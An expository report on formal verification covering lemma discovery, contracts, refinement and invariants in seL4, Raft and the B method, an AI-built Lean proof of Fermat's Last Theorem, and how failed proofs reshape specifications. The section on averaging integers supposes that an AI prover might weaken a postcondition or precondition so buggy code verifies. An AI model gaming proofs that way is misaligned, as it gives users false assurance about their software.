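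A different repair is needed when no known rule can move the extra pieces. Bundy describes a proof stuck at (t ++ k) ++ [h]. The hypothesis would apply if the expression had the form t ++ (something), so the missing lemma must turn (X ++ Y) ++ Z into X ++ F(Y, Z) for some unknown F. Trying to prove this by induction shows that F is ++, which makes the lemma associativity.

The critics have a mixed record. Johansson reports that the simplest one, which generalizes repeated terms after the hypothesis has been used, often worked well. But when researchers reimplemented another critic, which guesses partly unknown lemmas, in the IsaPlanner system, they found that it rarely applied and had too many possibilities to search. The IsaCoSy program was better at finding the lemmas for difficult proofs, although it could be very slow. It ignores the goal and generates equations about the available functions,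 from smallest to largest. It then discards those with counterexamples and tries to prove the rest. Houdini handles candidate invariants in a similar way.

### Why the goal does not determine its lemmas

Logicians use the cut rule to describe how lemmas work in a proof. To prove a goal from some assumptions, one may prove a lemma from those assumptions and then prove the goal with the lemma's help. The rule is hard to apply when working backwards from the goal because the lemma, in Johansson's words, "can be any formula".

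In the 1930s the logician Gerhard Gentzen proved that pure logic can do without this rule. Carbone and Semmes explain in *Making proofs without Modus Ponens* that any proof in first-order logic can be converted into one without cuts, in which every formula is part of the statement being proved. In principle, a prover could then find everything it needs by breaking down the goal.

A proof can be much longer without lemmas. One example is the pigeonhole principle: if n + 1 balls go into n boxes, some box contains at least two balls. It can be written in propositional logic, with one true-or-false variable for each pairing of a ball with a box. The length of the proof then grows exponentially in n without lemmas, but no faster than a polynomial in n with them.

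Lemmas can shorten proofs far more once statements can contain "for all" and "there exists". *Explosion and Cut Required* (Heck, 2022) quotes a discussion by the logician Harvey Friedman of a property that holds for 0 and, whenever it holds for a number, also holds for the next. The theorem is that the property holds for 2^2^2^2^2^2^2^2. The proof would take about ten pages of ordinary mathematical text with lemmas, but would not fit in the solar system without them.

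*Sharpened Lower Bounds for Cut Elimination* (Buss, 2012) analyzes theorems of this kind. Without lemmas, the proof must apply the rule "if it holds for n, it holds for n + 1" separately to each number. The short proof instead defines a new property: x has it if, whenever the original property holds for some number y, it also holds for y + 2^x. The new property also passes from x to x + 1, because adding 2^x twice is the same as adding 2^(x + 1). Proving the new property for x is therefore enough to prove the original one for 2^x. Each repetition of the construction adds another exponential. These helper properties do not appear in the goal, so someone has to think of them.

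Gentzen's theorem is of little use for proofs about programs. Bundy notes that it fails for theories with induction, where some goals have no proof unless one first finds a lemma or a generalization. For example, the proof of rev(rev(l)) = l gets stuck without an extra fact such as rev(xs ++ ys) = rev(ys) ++ rev(xs), even though the goal mentions only rev.

### Contracts as lemmas with two users

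The lemma about insert can also serve as the contract of a helper function:

```
insert(x, ys)
    requires: ys is sorted
    ensures:  the result is sorted
```

A verifier such as Dafny can use a helper function's contract to check the function and its callers separately. At each call, it must prove the precondition and may then assume the postcondition. When checking the function's body, it may assume the precondition and must prove the postcondition.

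Suppose the top-level specification of insertion sort requires the output to be sorted and to contain the same elements as the input. The contract above is too weak to prove this. A version of insert that always returned [] would satisfy the contract, and the sort would then lose every element. The real insert doesn't do this, but the proof of the sort still fails because it can use only the contract.

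Making a contract stronger can cause the opposite problem. If we delete the precondition, the caller no longer has to show that the list it passes is sorted, but the helper can no longer guarantee its postcondition. For example, insert(2, [3, 1]) puts 2 in front because 2 is less than 3, and returns [2, 3, 1], which is not sorted. The verifier reports an error in insert, even though insertion sort never passes it an unsorted list. Requiring x to be no larger than anything in ys would make the helper's proof trivial, but the caller could not guarantee that.

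The contract is also too weak for insert's call to itself. To insert 5 into [3, 7], the code puts 3 in front of the result of insert(5, [7]). The contract guarantees only that this result is sorted, so it allows the result to be [1], and [3, 1] is not sorted. Like s ≥ i in the summation program, the contract is true but not inductive.

Both proofs work with a second postcondition stating that the result contains exactly x and the elements of ys, counting repetitions. The inner call must then return 5 and 7 in order, so 3 can go in front. The proof may assume the contract for the inner call, like an induction hypothesis, because that call works on a shorter list. In a proof assistant, the weaker lemma would be enough to show that the result is sorted, because the proof can use the helper's code to determine which element of the inner result comes first. When that code is hidden, the contract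 has to provide this information.

In return, a programmer can rewrite insert without changing the caller's proof, as long as the new code still meets the contract. Different people or AI agents can also work on the two proofs at the same time.

### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

The largest known proof assembled from separately checked statements is in number theory rather than program verification. In August 2026, Anthropic's AI model Claude completed a Lean proof of Fermat's Last Theorem, which states that no positive integers a, b and c satisfy aⁿ + bⁿ = cⁿ for any n > 2. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports that people wrote the one-line statement of the goal. The finished proof contains 29,511 theorems, about 533,000 further lemmas local to individual files, and 13 million lines of Lean. The run took 11 days. Breaking down the goal could have produced almost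 none of these theorems and lemmas, because the proof uses elliptic curves and modular forms, which the goal does not mention.

Several earlier attempts had failed. Anthropic reports that the agents had some early success but soon lost track of the project's state and stopped working together effectively. Their work still supplied about 7% of the final proof's lines, excluding boilerplate.

Prove2Me, a platform from Tianyi Peng's group at Columbia University, made the difference. It keeps a shared graph of theorem statements, each linked to the statements its proof relies on. The agents used the graph to decide what to prove next, so they depended less on their own memory, and dozens of them could work in parallel. The platform stored statements and proofs in separate files, which made compilation faster. It also kept a plain-language description of each statement so that agents could search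 for results to reuse.

Prove2Me checked each proof against only the statements it relied on, much as Dafny checks a caller against a helper's contract. An agent could therefore finish a proof before those statements had been proved. The last open statement was proved on the final evening, and within seconds the platform marked everything that depended on it as proved, including Fermat's Last Theorem.

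Under this arrangement a false statement cannot lead to a false theorem, but it can waste a lot of work, because agents may build on it before anyone discovers that it has no proof. Other agents therefore usually checked a statement before anyone tried to prove it. In one of several examples Anthropic gives, a lemma passed a review on the last morning, and then a second agent found a counterexample by computing a case the reviewer had only argued about. In another, about an hour and a half before the end, an agent realized that it had approved a false lemma because it had wrongly canceled a multiplication from both sides of an equation. The same mistake is possible in arithmetic modulo 4, where 2 × 1 equals 2 × 3 although 1 and 3 differ.

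Statements could also be more general than the proof needed. On the fourth day, one agent estimated that a lemma about a class of elliptic curves would take a few days. Another noticed that the lemma depended on Ribet's level-lowering theorem, which the project expected to take months. Fermat's Last Theorem involves only one kind of curve in that class, and for that kind there was a shortcut. The finished proof contains the field's major theorems only in the special cases it needs, and its documentation warns against citing them as formalizations of the general results.

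People did little to steer the choice of statements during the run. They wrote no mathematics beyond the goal and occasionally commented on priorities. Anthropic's examples include "Jacobian as a scheme sounds high priority" and a request to finish Mazur's theorem soon. But mathematicians had already chosen the main steps. The agents followed a published exposition of Andrew Wiles's 1995 proof, took the opening reduction from a plan by a project at Imperial College London, and adapted 106 files from earlier formalizations. The run shows that AI provers can work out tens of thousands of detailed statements when the main steps are known, but it is weaker evidence that they could have found those steps themselves.

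Checking proofs one at a time can miss two theorems that each rely on the other. After the run, the team recompiled all 29,511 proofs and built them as a single Lean project, which would have failed if anything had remained unproved. The comparator tool confirmed that the result was exactly the intended theorem, and a second, independently written checker also accepted the proof.

Working in isolation also led to a lot of repetition. By Claude's count, about two in five theorem statements in the proof files repeat one from another file word for word, and one basic lemma appears in more than 300 files. Maintaining the proof also takes considerable work. Moving it from Lean 4.30 to 4.33 changed 26% of the proof files, and 19% needed individual repairs.

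## Refinement layers and system-wide invariants

The contract of insert describes the same lists that its code works on. In larger programs, users often think about one kind of object while the code handles another, such as a set stored as an array or a file stored as scattered disk blocks. The proof then has to connect two descriptions of the system, usually by refinement.

### A set stored as an array

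Suppose the top-level specification describes a set of whole numbers, S, and the program keeps an array, a:

| Operation | Effect on the set S | What the code does with the array a |
|---|---|---|
| insert(x) | adds x, unless it is already there | appends x at the end |
| remove(x) | takes x out, if it is there | deletes the first x it finds, if any, and closes the gap |
| member(x) | answers whether x is in S | searches a for x |

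The set is the abstract model and the array program is the concrete one. Cock, Klein and Sewell define refinement between two such models in *Secure Microkernels, State Monads and Scalable Refinement*. The concrete model refines the abstract one if, whenever both start in the same external situation and receive the same sequence of events, every possible result of the concrete model is also a possible result of the abstract one.

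Nobody can check every sequence of events one by one, because there are infinitely many. The standard method, forward simulation, reduces the problem to single steps, much as an invariant reduces a loop to a single pass. The prover chooses a refinement relation R, a formula that says which concrete states represent which abstract states. In this example, R says that S contains exactly the numbers that occur in a, so [3, 5] and [5, 3] both represent {3, 5}. Three conditions then need proof:

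1. R links every concrete starting state to an abstract starting state. Here, it links the empty array to the empty set.
2. If R links a concrete state s to an abstract state σ, and the concrete model can step from s to s′, then the abstract model can take a corresponding step from σ to some σ′ such that R links s′ to σ′.
3. States that R links look the same from outside. Here, member(x) must give the same answer for both.

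The third condition rules out a badly chosen R. A relation that linked every array to every set would meet the first two conditions whatever the code did. But it would also link [3] to the empty set, and member(3) gives different answers for the two. R does not appear in the finished theorem, which states only that the program refines the specification.

The code for insert meets the second condition, since appending x to an array that represents S gives an array that represents S with x added. The code for remove does not meet it. For example, R links [3, 5, 3] to {3, 5}. Removing 3 deletes only the first 3 and leaves [5, 3], which still represents {3, 5}, but the abstract operation produces {5}.

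A user can reach this state by inserting 3, then 5, then 3 again, so the failed proof has exposed a bug. After removing 3, the user will still find it in the set. Course slides from the University of Washington (2020) present the same bug in a set of characters as an exercise in finding the error. Perhaps insert should not add a character that is already there, or delete should remove every copy. The slides recommend settling the question by writing an invariant that specifies whether the list may contain duplicates.

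If the programmer adds the invariant that `a` has no duplicates, `remove` is correct as it stands, but `insert` has to search the array before appending. If duplicates are allowed, `remove` has to delete every match and can no longer stop at the first. The top-level specification allows both designs, so the programmer has to pick one, perhaps based on which operation users call more often. The choice also affects future code. For example, an operation that counts the set's elements can return the array's length only if there are no duplicates.

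If insert had checked for duplicates from the start, the proof of remove would still have failed at the same state, [3, 5, 3]. But the program could never have reached that state, so the state would have been a counterexample to induction, not a sign of a bug.

Proofs of this kind go back to Hoare's *Proof of Correctness of Data Representations* (1972). They work even if the abstract model leaves some choices open. Suppose the specification has an operation that returns any element of the set. The code can always return the first element of the array, because the specification allows that answer.

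Like a Hoare triple, refinement doesn't guarantee that the program stops, since a program that runs forever produces no results. A crash may also produce no result, so Cock and colleagues strengthen the second condition to let the concrete model fail only where the abstract one can. Proving that the most abstract model never fails is then enough to show that the models refining it never fail.

### The three layers of seL4

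Klein, Elphinstone and colleagues (2009), in *seL4*, describe how they used refinement to verify a complete operating system kernel, the part of the system that has unlimited access to the hardware. seL4 is a microkernel, so device drivers and most other services run outside it as ordinary programs. This kept the kernel down to 8,700 lines of C and 600 lines of assembly.

The Isabelle proof connects three descriptions of the kernel. The abstract specification defines what each system call does, down to the binary format of its arguments, in 4,900 lines. The executable specification adds the algorithms and data structures and is 13,000 lines long. The C code is 15,000 lines long after a tool translates it into Isabelle. The team proved that the executable specification refines the abstract one and that the C code refines the executable one, so the C code also refines the abstract specification.

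The scheduler, which decides what runs next, shows how the layers differ. In the abstract specification, the scheduler may choose any thread that is ready to run, or the idle thread. The executable specification searches a series of queues, starting with the highest priority. The C code does the same with pointers and packed bits. The queues repeat information in the threads' records, so the proof also needs an invariant that the queues and records agree. Elsewhere, a tree in the abstract specification becomes a doubly linked list with information about levels. The refinement relation must define which lists represent which trees, just as R does for arrays and sets.

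A tool generated the executable specification in Isabelle from a Haskell prototype that the kernel's designers had written and could run on simulated hardware. When only the first refinement proof was complete, Cock and colleagues had to assume that this tool was correct. The second proof made the assumption unnecessary because the combined theorem relates the abstract specification directly to the C code, so a translation mistake could make the proof fail but could not make the theorem misleading.

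The tool that translates the C code is part of the trusted base because its output appears in the theorem. When the 2009 proof was finished, the trusted base also included the compiler, the assembly code, the hardware and about 1,200 lines of startup code.

Given the refinement theorem, any property proved as a Hoare triple about the abstract specification also holds for the C code. Some security properties, such as confidentiality, do not carry over so simply. Klein and colleagues accept that the code can still share the specification's bugs, but point out that the specification uses simpler concepts and is a third as long as the C code when both are written in the same notation.

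According to *PROMISE* (2026), a study of automated proof, the seL4 repository now includes proofs about access control and information flow. For users who rely only on those security theorems, the abstract specification is intermediate, as the system-call specifications are in xv6's console proof.

### Invariants of a whole kernel

When a system call begins, the proof can assume nothing about the kernel's state beyond the invariants. Klein and colleagues proved more than 150 invariants, about 75 for the abstract specification and 80 for the executable one. They needed none for the C code.

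A loop invariant constrains only one piece of code, but every system call must preserve every kernel invariant. This includes invariants about a single queue, because a pointer error in unrelated code could corrupt that queue. Some invariants also fail briefly during an operation, such as inserting an element into a linked list, so the designers let interrupts take effect at only a few chosen points.

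Klein and colleagues sort the invariants into four groups:

- Low-level memory invariants state, for example, that kernel objects do not overlap and that none is at address 0.
- Typing invariants state that every reference the kernel might use points to an object of the expected type.
- Data-structure invariants state, for example, that the forward and backward links of a list match.
- Algorithmic invariants depend on how seL4 in particular works. One of them is that if a thread's reply capability exists, the thread is waiting for a reply. This group includes the most complex invariants and took most of the proof effort.

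The typing invariants are simple to state, and Isabelle can show automatically that large parts of the code preserve them. The difficulty comes from removing an object and reusing its memory for an object of another type. Most of the other invariants exist because of these two operations.

In seL4, a program can act on a kernel object only through a capability, a protected token that gives its holder certain rights to the object. An "untyped" capability lets its holder create new objects in a region of memory. A derivation tree records which capabilities came from which. Before the kernel reuses the region, it must ensure that nothing still refers to an object there. Searching all of memory would be slow, so the kernel checks only whether the untyped capability has children in the tree, which takes one pointer comparison.

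The typing invariants do not show that this shortcut is safe. They allow a state in which the untyped capability has no children but a thread elsewhere still refers to an object in its region. If the kernel reused the memory, that reference would point to the wrong kind of object. The kernel never gets into this state, so this is another counterexample to induction. To rule it out, Klein and colleagues use a chain of further invariants, which in simplified form includes the following:

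1. If an object contains references to other objects, then a capability to it exists somewhere.
2. If an object lies in the region of an untyped capability, then every capability to the object is a descendant of the untyped one.
3. If object x refers to object y, then y contains a reference that leads back to x, directly or through other objects.

Suppose that an untyped capability has no children. The second invariant then implies that no capabilities to the objects in its region exist, and the first implies that these objects contain no references. The third invariant requires any object referred to from elsewhere to contain a reference back, so nothing elsewhere refers to these objects. The kernel can therefore reuse the memory. The team also had to prove that deleting an object preserves the invariants used in this argument.

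Users of seL4 have no reason to ask for any of these three statements, but the kernel's programmers relied on them. Cock and colleagues report that the programmers usually knew the invariants precisely and could explain why a certain check was unnecessary. The proof required conversations with the programmers, and some security flaws came to light in them.

The verification team began with the typing invariants and worked out the rest from proofs that failed. Several times they hoped a simple version of an invariant would be enough, but found after several thousand lines of proof that one operation needed the complex version. In hindsight, Cock and colleagues would have started with the strongest invariant they thought they could prove. Adding clauses one failure at a time suits IC3, which can try a candidate quickly, but is laborious when people have to write thousands of lines of proof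 to find out that a candidate is too weak.

AI agents have had a related problem. *Extending concurrent separation logic to the hardware level* reports that the agents verifying xv6 came up with file-system invariants, such as limits on link counts, that were strong enough to prove the kernel safe. But these invariants did not connect the blocks on disk to abstract files and directories, which the proof of consistency after a reboot required. In the terms used here, the agents had invariants of the concrete state but lacked an adequate refinement relation.

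Another agent was supposed to add an abstraction layer for virtual memory so that other specifications would not have to mention the kernel's page table. Instead, it began adding the individual bits of page-table entries to every specification. In both cases, people watched for several days, discarded the work and started again with a more precise goal, which they could state only because of the failed attempt.

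### What the effort figures show

Klein and colleagues give unusually detailed figures for the work on seL4:

| Work | Effort |
|---|---|
| Abstract specification | about 4 person-months |
| Haskell prototype, including design, documentation and testing | about 2 person-years |
| Setting up the translation into the executable specification | 3 person-months |
| C code | about 2 person-months |
| First refinement proof (abstract to executable) | 8 person-years |
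| Second refinement proof (executable to C) | less than 3 person-years |
| General proof tools, frameworks and libraries | about 9 person-years |

The two refinement proofs took 11 person-years of work specific to seL4. Adding the work on general tools gives the 20 person-years that Kleppmann quotes. Klein and colleagues estimated that a similar proof for a new kernel would take six person-years.

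About 80% of the effort on the first refinement went into invariants and 20% into showing that the two models correspond. The invariants therefore took about 6.4 person-years, or 19 times the effort of writing the abstract specification. The 80% includes both deciding what the invariants should be and proving that every system call preserves them. Klein and colleagues do not give separate figures for the two, so their data do not show whether most of the specification work was done during the proof.

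The proving may have taken more time. Cock and colleagues suspected that the total effort grew with the square of the kernel's size. Nearly every feature of a microkernel depends on the others, so a larger kernel has more invariants and more code that must preserve each one. If they were right, even someone who knew all 150 invariants at the start would have needed years to complete the proof.

The figures also leave out some specification work, or count it as something else. The 4 person-months for the abstract specification do not include the hundreds of changes the team made to it during the proofs. The 2 person-years for the Haskell prototype count as kernel development, although the prototype is the source of the executable specification. The programmers learned the invariants by designing the kernel, and nobody recorded how much time that learning took. The total specification work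 could therefore be well above or below 6.4 person-years.

Later changes to the kernel give a better measure of the work required when invariants have to change. One new system call, which combined a short sequence of existing ones, took a day to design and implement and less than a week to verify. The team also added reply capabilities, which the kernel creates during communication between programs and deletes after a single use. This changed less than 5% of the code but took about a person-year to verify. Existing invariants relied on the kernel creating and deleting capabilities only under carefully controlled conditions, and some of those conditions did not hold in the new code. The team had to write special-case proofs or change the invariants, and each changed invariant needed a new proof for the whole kernel.

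Recent AI experiments on seL4 mostly focus on proving theorems that people have already stated. *PROMISE* tests language models on 223 theorems from the seL4 repository. *Neuro-Symbolic Proof Generation for Scaling Systems Software Verification* (2026) also uses existing theorems and has a model suggest proof steps one at a time. Because people had already worked out what to prove, success on these tests would not show that a model could have found seL4's invariants.

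### Ninety invariants for Raft

Raft is a protocol that keeps copies of data consistent across several machines, even when some crash or the network loses, duplicates or reorders messages. In *Planning for Change in a Formal Verification of the Raft Consensus Protocol* (2016), Woos, Wilcox and colleagues verified an implementation of Raft in Rocq with Verdi, their framework for distributed systems. The top-level specification, linearizability, requires the cluster to behave toward its clients like a single machine that executes one command at a time. If a command is sent after the reply to an earlier one, it must also take effect after the earlier one.

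The implementation has 530 lines of code. The proof has 50,000 lines and uses 90 invariants, about 85 on the cluster's internal state and five on what clients can observe. That is roughly one invariant for every six lines of code, compared with one for every 58 lines of C in seL4. Rocq code is more compact than C, so the comparison is rough, but it suggests that a program's size is a poor predictor of how many invariants its proof will need.

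One of the invariants is that each term, or period between elections, has at most one leader. Informally, this holds because a leader needs votes from a majority of the machines, any two majorities share a machine, and no machine votes for two candidates in the same term. But a running machine only has to remember its vote in the current term, so the state of the system does not contain the earlier votes that this argument relies on.

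Woos and colleagues therefore added ghost variables, which exist only in the proof. One records every vote a machine has ever cast, and another records who voted for it in each term. These variables let the team express the argument about majorities as a set of invariants that Rocq can check. To prove Raft correct, they had to extend the description of the system's state before they could write down some of the properties they needed.

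A proof may also need prophecy variables, which encode future events. Leslie Lamport explains their origin in a note on *The Existence of Refinement Mappings*, his paper with Martín Abadi. By the mid-1980s, researchers knew that they sometimes had to add history variables, which record past events. Jim Saxe then found a simple example for which these were not enough, and Lamport introduced prophecy variables to handle it.

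Forward simulation can fail even when a program refines its abstract model. Suppose the abstract model tosses a coin at the first event and reveals the result at the second, while the program tosses the coin and reveals the result at the second. Users cannot tell the difference, so the program refines the abstract model. But after the first event, the result in the abstract model is already fixed as, for example, heads, while the program can still produce tails, so forward simulation fails. A prophecy variable solves this by adding a guess about the later toss to the program's state.

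Raft's designers had published a list of its main properties, but formalizing these properties was only part of the work. Woos and colleagues describe a cycle in which they wrote a proof on paper, translated it into Rocq and got stuck on a detail the paper proof had missed. They then changed the plan, the definitions and the theorem statements, and repaired every proof that no longer worked. Getting stuck, restating and repairing took most of the effort. This is more direct evidence of specification work during a proof than the seL4 figures, although they do not give the hours spent on each stage of the cycle.

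In the early stages, a change of plan could mean updating nearly every line of the proof. To reduce this work, the team put the statement of each invariant in a separate file from its proof, as Prove2Me later did for Fermat's Last Theorem. Rechecking after an edit became more than 100 times faster. The team also based the internal invariants' proofs on a shared induction argument. When they later swapped two function calls so that clients would get answers sooner, they repaired that argument in about three hours, and all 85 internal invariants were valid again. The five external invariants did not use the shared argument and took about as long to repair.

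### Refinement steps as design documents

Engineers who use the B method write invariants into the design itself, whereas most invariants in the seL4 and Raft projects were part of a proof that users would never read. The French computer scientist Jean-Raymond Abrial introduced the method in the early 1990s, and a later version, Event-B, extends it from software to whole systems. The engineers start with a very simple model and add detail in a series of refinements, and each model has its own named invariants. A gluing invariant links a model's variables to those of the model it refines, and serves as the refinement relation.

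A standard teaching example for Event-B is a system that controls traffic on a narrow bridge to an island. The first model has a single variable n, the number of cars on the bridge and the island together, and the invariant n ≤ d, where d is the maximum allowed. The first refinement replaces n with three variables that count the cars driving toward the island (a), on the island (b), and driving back (c). The gluing invariant is a + b + c = n. Another new invariant is that a = 0 or c = 0, since cars must not drive in both directions at once.

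This last invariant is a safety requirement that could not be stated in the first model, which did not distinguish the bridge from the island. In this report's terms, it belongs to the top-level specification, although it appears in a refinement layer. Someone who read only the first model and left the rest to an AI prover would have no assurance that cars could not meet head-on.

The method has had its greatest industrial success on railways. In *A History of Formal Methods in Railways* (2026), ter Beek, Fantechi and colleagues describe its use for the driverless Line 14 of the Paris metro. The safety-critical software, which locates trains, supervises their speed and applies the brakes, took more than 115,000 lines of B and produced 27,800 proof obligations. Tools proved more than 90% of these automatically. The engineers refined the models until the models used only a restricted part of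 B, and a code generator then translated them into the final Ada program. The engineers relied on the proofs instead of unit testing the safety-critical components, then tested the integrated system.

Tools could also write some refinement steps long before language models. For the Canarsie Line of the New York subway, Siemens relied heavily on tools such as BART, which uses a set of rules to generate more detailed B models. The company concluded that development, including certification, had cost less than with conventional methods. But outside the railways, industrial use of the original B method has recently declined. Ter Beek and colleagues attribute this mainly to the expertise the method requires and the cost of the proofs.

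In one example, Alstom used the B method to develop a controller that keeps metro trains a safe distance apart. The refinement proofs guaranteed that the software conformed to its specification, but not that the specified algorithm would keep the trains apart. Engineers later built Event-B models that related the trains' actual positions to the zones the software calculates around them, and used these models to verify the safety properties.

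## How failed proofs change the top-level specification

The refinement proofs for Alstom's train controller succeeded without showing that the specified algorithm would keep trains apart. A failed proof can at least prompt people to recheck the specification. But the specification is only one of the things that may be wrong, and the failure alone doesn't show which.

### What a failed proof can mean

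A proof can fail for at least five reasons:

| Cause | Example | What has to change |
|---|---|---|
| The prover is too weak | Boogie needed much more guidance to verify selection sort, although the code was right | The tool or the guidance |
| An invariant or lemma is missing | The summation proof fails without i ≤ n | An intermediate specification |
| The code is wrong | `remove` deletes only the first copy of a number | The code |
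| The specification is false | A contract requires a list of length n for every integer n, including negative ones | The top-level specification |
| An assumption is unstated | The summation program's contract omits n ≥ 0 | The top-level specification |

A weak prover or a missing invariant is a problem with the proof, and users of the program don't need to know about it. Wrong code, a false specification and an unstated assumption are harder to tell apart because they can all show up as an input for which the program's result violates the postcondition. For example, without its precondition, the summation program returns 0 for n = −3, but the postcondition requires 3. A programmer could change the code to return 3, change the postcondition to require 0 for negative n, or add the precondition n ≥ 0. Each choice leads to a valid proof, so somebody has to know what the program is for to choose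 between them.

When the prover is too weak, there is no such input to examine, so people may keep searching for a proof that is out of reach. An extreme case comes from CLEVER, a set of 161 small programming problems in Lean that Sosso, Arora and Spitters (2026) checked for errors in *Isomorphism Is Not Enough*. One problem concerns the sequence that starts from a given number and repeatedly halves it if it is even, or triples it and adds 1 if it is odd. Proving a program correct for this problem essentially requires proving the Collatz conjecture, which states that the sequence always reaches 1. No one has shown that the specification is false, but it is useless as a test of a prover.

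### The average of two integers

The following function should return the average of two 32-bit integers:

```
average(a, b)
    ensures: result = (a + b)/2, rounded down
    return (a + b)/2
```

The "+" in the contract is ordinary addition, but in the code it is 32-bit addition, which wraps around when the result falls outside the range −2,147,483,648 to 2,147,483,647, like the arithmetic of Hoare's toy machine. To keep the example simple, halving rounds down in both.

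If a and b are both 2,000,000,000, their sum is 4,000,000,000, which is too large. The machine's result is lower by 2³², or 4,294,967,296, which makes it −294,967,296. Half of that is −147,483,648, so the function returns a negative average of two positive numbers. The proof fails, and a solver can report this pair of inputs. At least four repairs would make the proof succeed:

| Repair | What users can rely on when a = b = 2,000,000,000 |
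|---|---|
| Rewrite the code to add in 64 bits | The result is 2,000,000,000 |
| Add a precondition that a + b fits into 32 bits | Nothing, but a verified caller cannot make this call |
| Model the program's integers as unbounded | The theorem gives 2,000,000,000, but the machine returns −147,483,648 |
| Weaken the postcondition to cover only sums that fit into 32 bits | Nothing, and the verifier allows the call |

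Rewriting the code is the only one of these repairs that keeps the original specification, and even here the proof is useful. A common alternative, a + (b − a)/2, gives the right answer for this pair. But with a = −2,000,000,000 and b = 2,000,000,000, the subtraction wraps around and the function returns −2,147,483,648 instead of 0, so a verifier would reject this version too. Adding in 64 bits works for all inputs, because the sum always fits and the average, which lies between a and b, fits in 32 bits.

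The precondition leaves the decision to the callers. Binary search, for example, repeatedly averages two positions in an array. If the array has at most 2³⁰ elements (about a billion), the sum of two positions always fits, and the caller can prove the precondition. If arrays can be larger, the caller's proof fails, and its programmer must choose among the same repairs.

If the proof treats integers as unbounded, the code and the text of the contract stay the same, but the theorem is about a program that no 32-bit machine runs. This is harmless if the compiler provides unbounded integers, but that amounts to rewriting the code and usually makes it slower. Klein and colleagues took the opposite approach for seL4. Even their abstract specification mostly uses machine words, such as 32-bit integers, so its readers can see some of the C code's size limits.

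A weaker postcondition resembles a precondition, except that callers don't have to prove anything before the call. The verifier reports an error only if a caller's own proof needs the result. A programmer could weaken the postcondition even less visibly by defining its "+" as 32-bit addition. The contract would look the same, but the buggy code would now satisfy it.

A verifier accepts all four repairs, so an AI prover whose only task is to produce a finished proof has no reason to choose the one users would want.

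### Preconditions and attackers

Preconditions are safe inside a fully verified program because the verifier checks them at every call. But nobody has verified the callers of a function that handles network messages or system calls, and some of them may be attackers. For such a function, a precondition that a + b fits into 32 bits assumes that no attacker will send two numbers whose sum is too large. If one does, the theorem doesn't cover what the program does next.

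In the seL4 proof's model, user programs can change any state they have access to, in any way. The theorem therefore covers malicious programs as well as correct or buggy ones, and the kernel has to check the arguments of each system call itself. Missing argument checks were among the main design errors that the first refinement proof exposed. If the specification had assumed valid arguments, the team could have finished the same proof with the checks still missing.

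Another common error in the design was an unstated, overly strong assumption about what is true inside the kernel while it runs. The team could look for an invariant that justified the assumption, and had to change the design if there was none.

### How often seL4's specifications changed

During the first refinement proof, the seL4 team made about 300 changes to the abstract specification, or roughly one for every 16 lines, and about 200 to the executable one. According to Klein and colleagues, about half of these changes related to bugs in the algorithms or the design, and the rest made the verification more convenient.

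The proof about the C code led to another 78 changes to the two specifications. Of these, 44 made the proof easier. The other 34 added implementation restrictions that users should know about, such as the maximum size of the identifiers for virtual address spaces. In these cases the specification had guaranteed more than the code could provide, and the team weakened the guarantee, as in the weaker contracts for the average.

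At this stage, however, the code changed more than the specifications. The proof uncovered 144 defects in the code and led to 54 further changes for convenience. Student projects and work on a version for another processor had already found 16 defects. None of the bugs found by the C proof was a flaw in an algorithm. They were mainly typos, misreadings of the specification, and places where a programmer had forgotten to update the code after the specification changed. For example, one line compared the interrupt controller's answer with NULL, although the controller signals "no interrupt" with the value 0xFF. Even so, many of these bugs could have crashed the kernel or created a security hole.

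Klein and colleagues attribute the lack of deeper bugs to the C programmers' use of a detailed specification that had already gone through the first proof. This suggests that the specifications had largely settled by then, although they were still changing.

The counts don't show how large the changes were, or how many of them a user of the kernel would have noticed. The designers were also still completing the kernel during the first proof, so some of the changes might have happened without it. But if the abstract specification had been locked, somebody would have had to review about 300 requests to change it. If bugs accounted for half of the changes in both specifications, about 150 of these requests would have been only to make the proof easier. The reviewer would have had to check that none of them weakened the guarantees to users.

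### A specification too loose for secrecy

A specification that is adequate for proving one theorem can be unusable for proving another. The seL4 team had this problem when they wanted to prove confidentiality, the property that programs cannot learn information they have no right to.

Suppose a spy can see which of two ready threads, A and B, runs next, while another program holds a secret that is either 0 or 1. The abstract scheduler may choose either thread whatever the secret is, so the spy learns nothing about the secret from the choice. Now suppose another scheduler runs A if the secret is 0 and B if it is 1. This scheduler refines the abstract one, because the abstract scheduler could have made each of the same choices, but it lets the spy read the secret.

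Refinement only removes possible behavior, so it preserves properties that concern one run at a time. For example, if no run of the abstract model crashes, no run of the code does either. But refinement may not preserve confidentiality, which depends on how runs compare. For every run with one value of the secret, there must be a run with the other value that looks the same to the spy, and refinement can remove that second run.

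Matichuk and Murray, in *Extensible Specifications for Automatic Re-Use of Specifications and Proofs*, concluded that confidentiality could not be proved from the original abstract specification. They needed a deterministic version, in which the current state determines each choice. The original left choices open in only three main places: the scheduler, the order in which the kernel hands out hardware identifiers for address spaces, and the order in which it deletes capabilities when a program revokes them. A separate deterministic specification would have repeated about 98% of the original. They would also have had to prove that it refined the original and update that proof whenever the kernel changed.

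The team altered about 2% of the abstract specification. At each open choice they added a placeholder for a rule that decides it, such as taking the first free identifier from a list. A guard around the placeholder discards any choice that the original specification would not have allowed. The specification behaves as before until the rules are supplied, which makes it deterministic. Any theorem about the version with placeholders holds in both cases, so the team did not have to prove the invariants and earlier security theorems twice. They changed only about 1,000 of the roughly 65,000 lines of existing proofs. When Matichuk and Murray described this work, the team had dealt with the identifiers and the deletions but was still designing a scheduler that would not leak secrets.

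The team had already used the original specification to prove integrity, which limits what programs can modify, and they did not regard it as a mistake. Because the specification does not fix a scheduler, the integrity theorem holds for every sensible one, and programmers can change the scheduler without affecting the theorem. A specification that was deterministic from the start would have lost this advantage. How much a specification should leave open depends on the properties people want to prove, and they may not know all of these when they write it.

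### Errors that AI agents found

CLEVER provides evidence about what AI agents do with faulty specifications. For each problem, an agent has to write a Lean specification from an English description and prove it equivalent to a human-written reference specification. It also has to write a program and prove that the program meets the reference. Sosso and colleagues ran three agents on all the problems: Claude Code with Opus 4.6, Codex with GPT-5.4, and OpenHands with Kimi K2.5. An agent could report that a task was impossible if it gave a supporting argument or a counterexample.

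Sosso and colleagues used Claude's reports to identify 80 of the 161 reference specifications as arguably wrong, and CLEVER's creators accepted all 80. A faulty helper definition in another problem brought the number of flawed problems to 81. GPT-5.4 and Kimi together flagged 77 of the 81.

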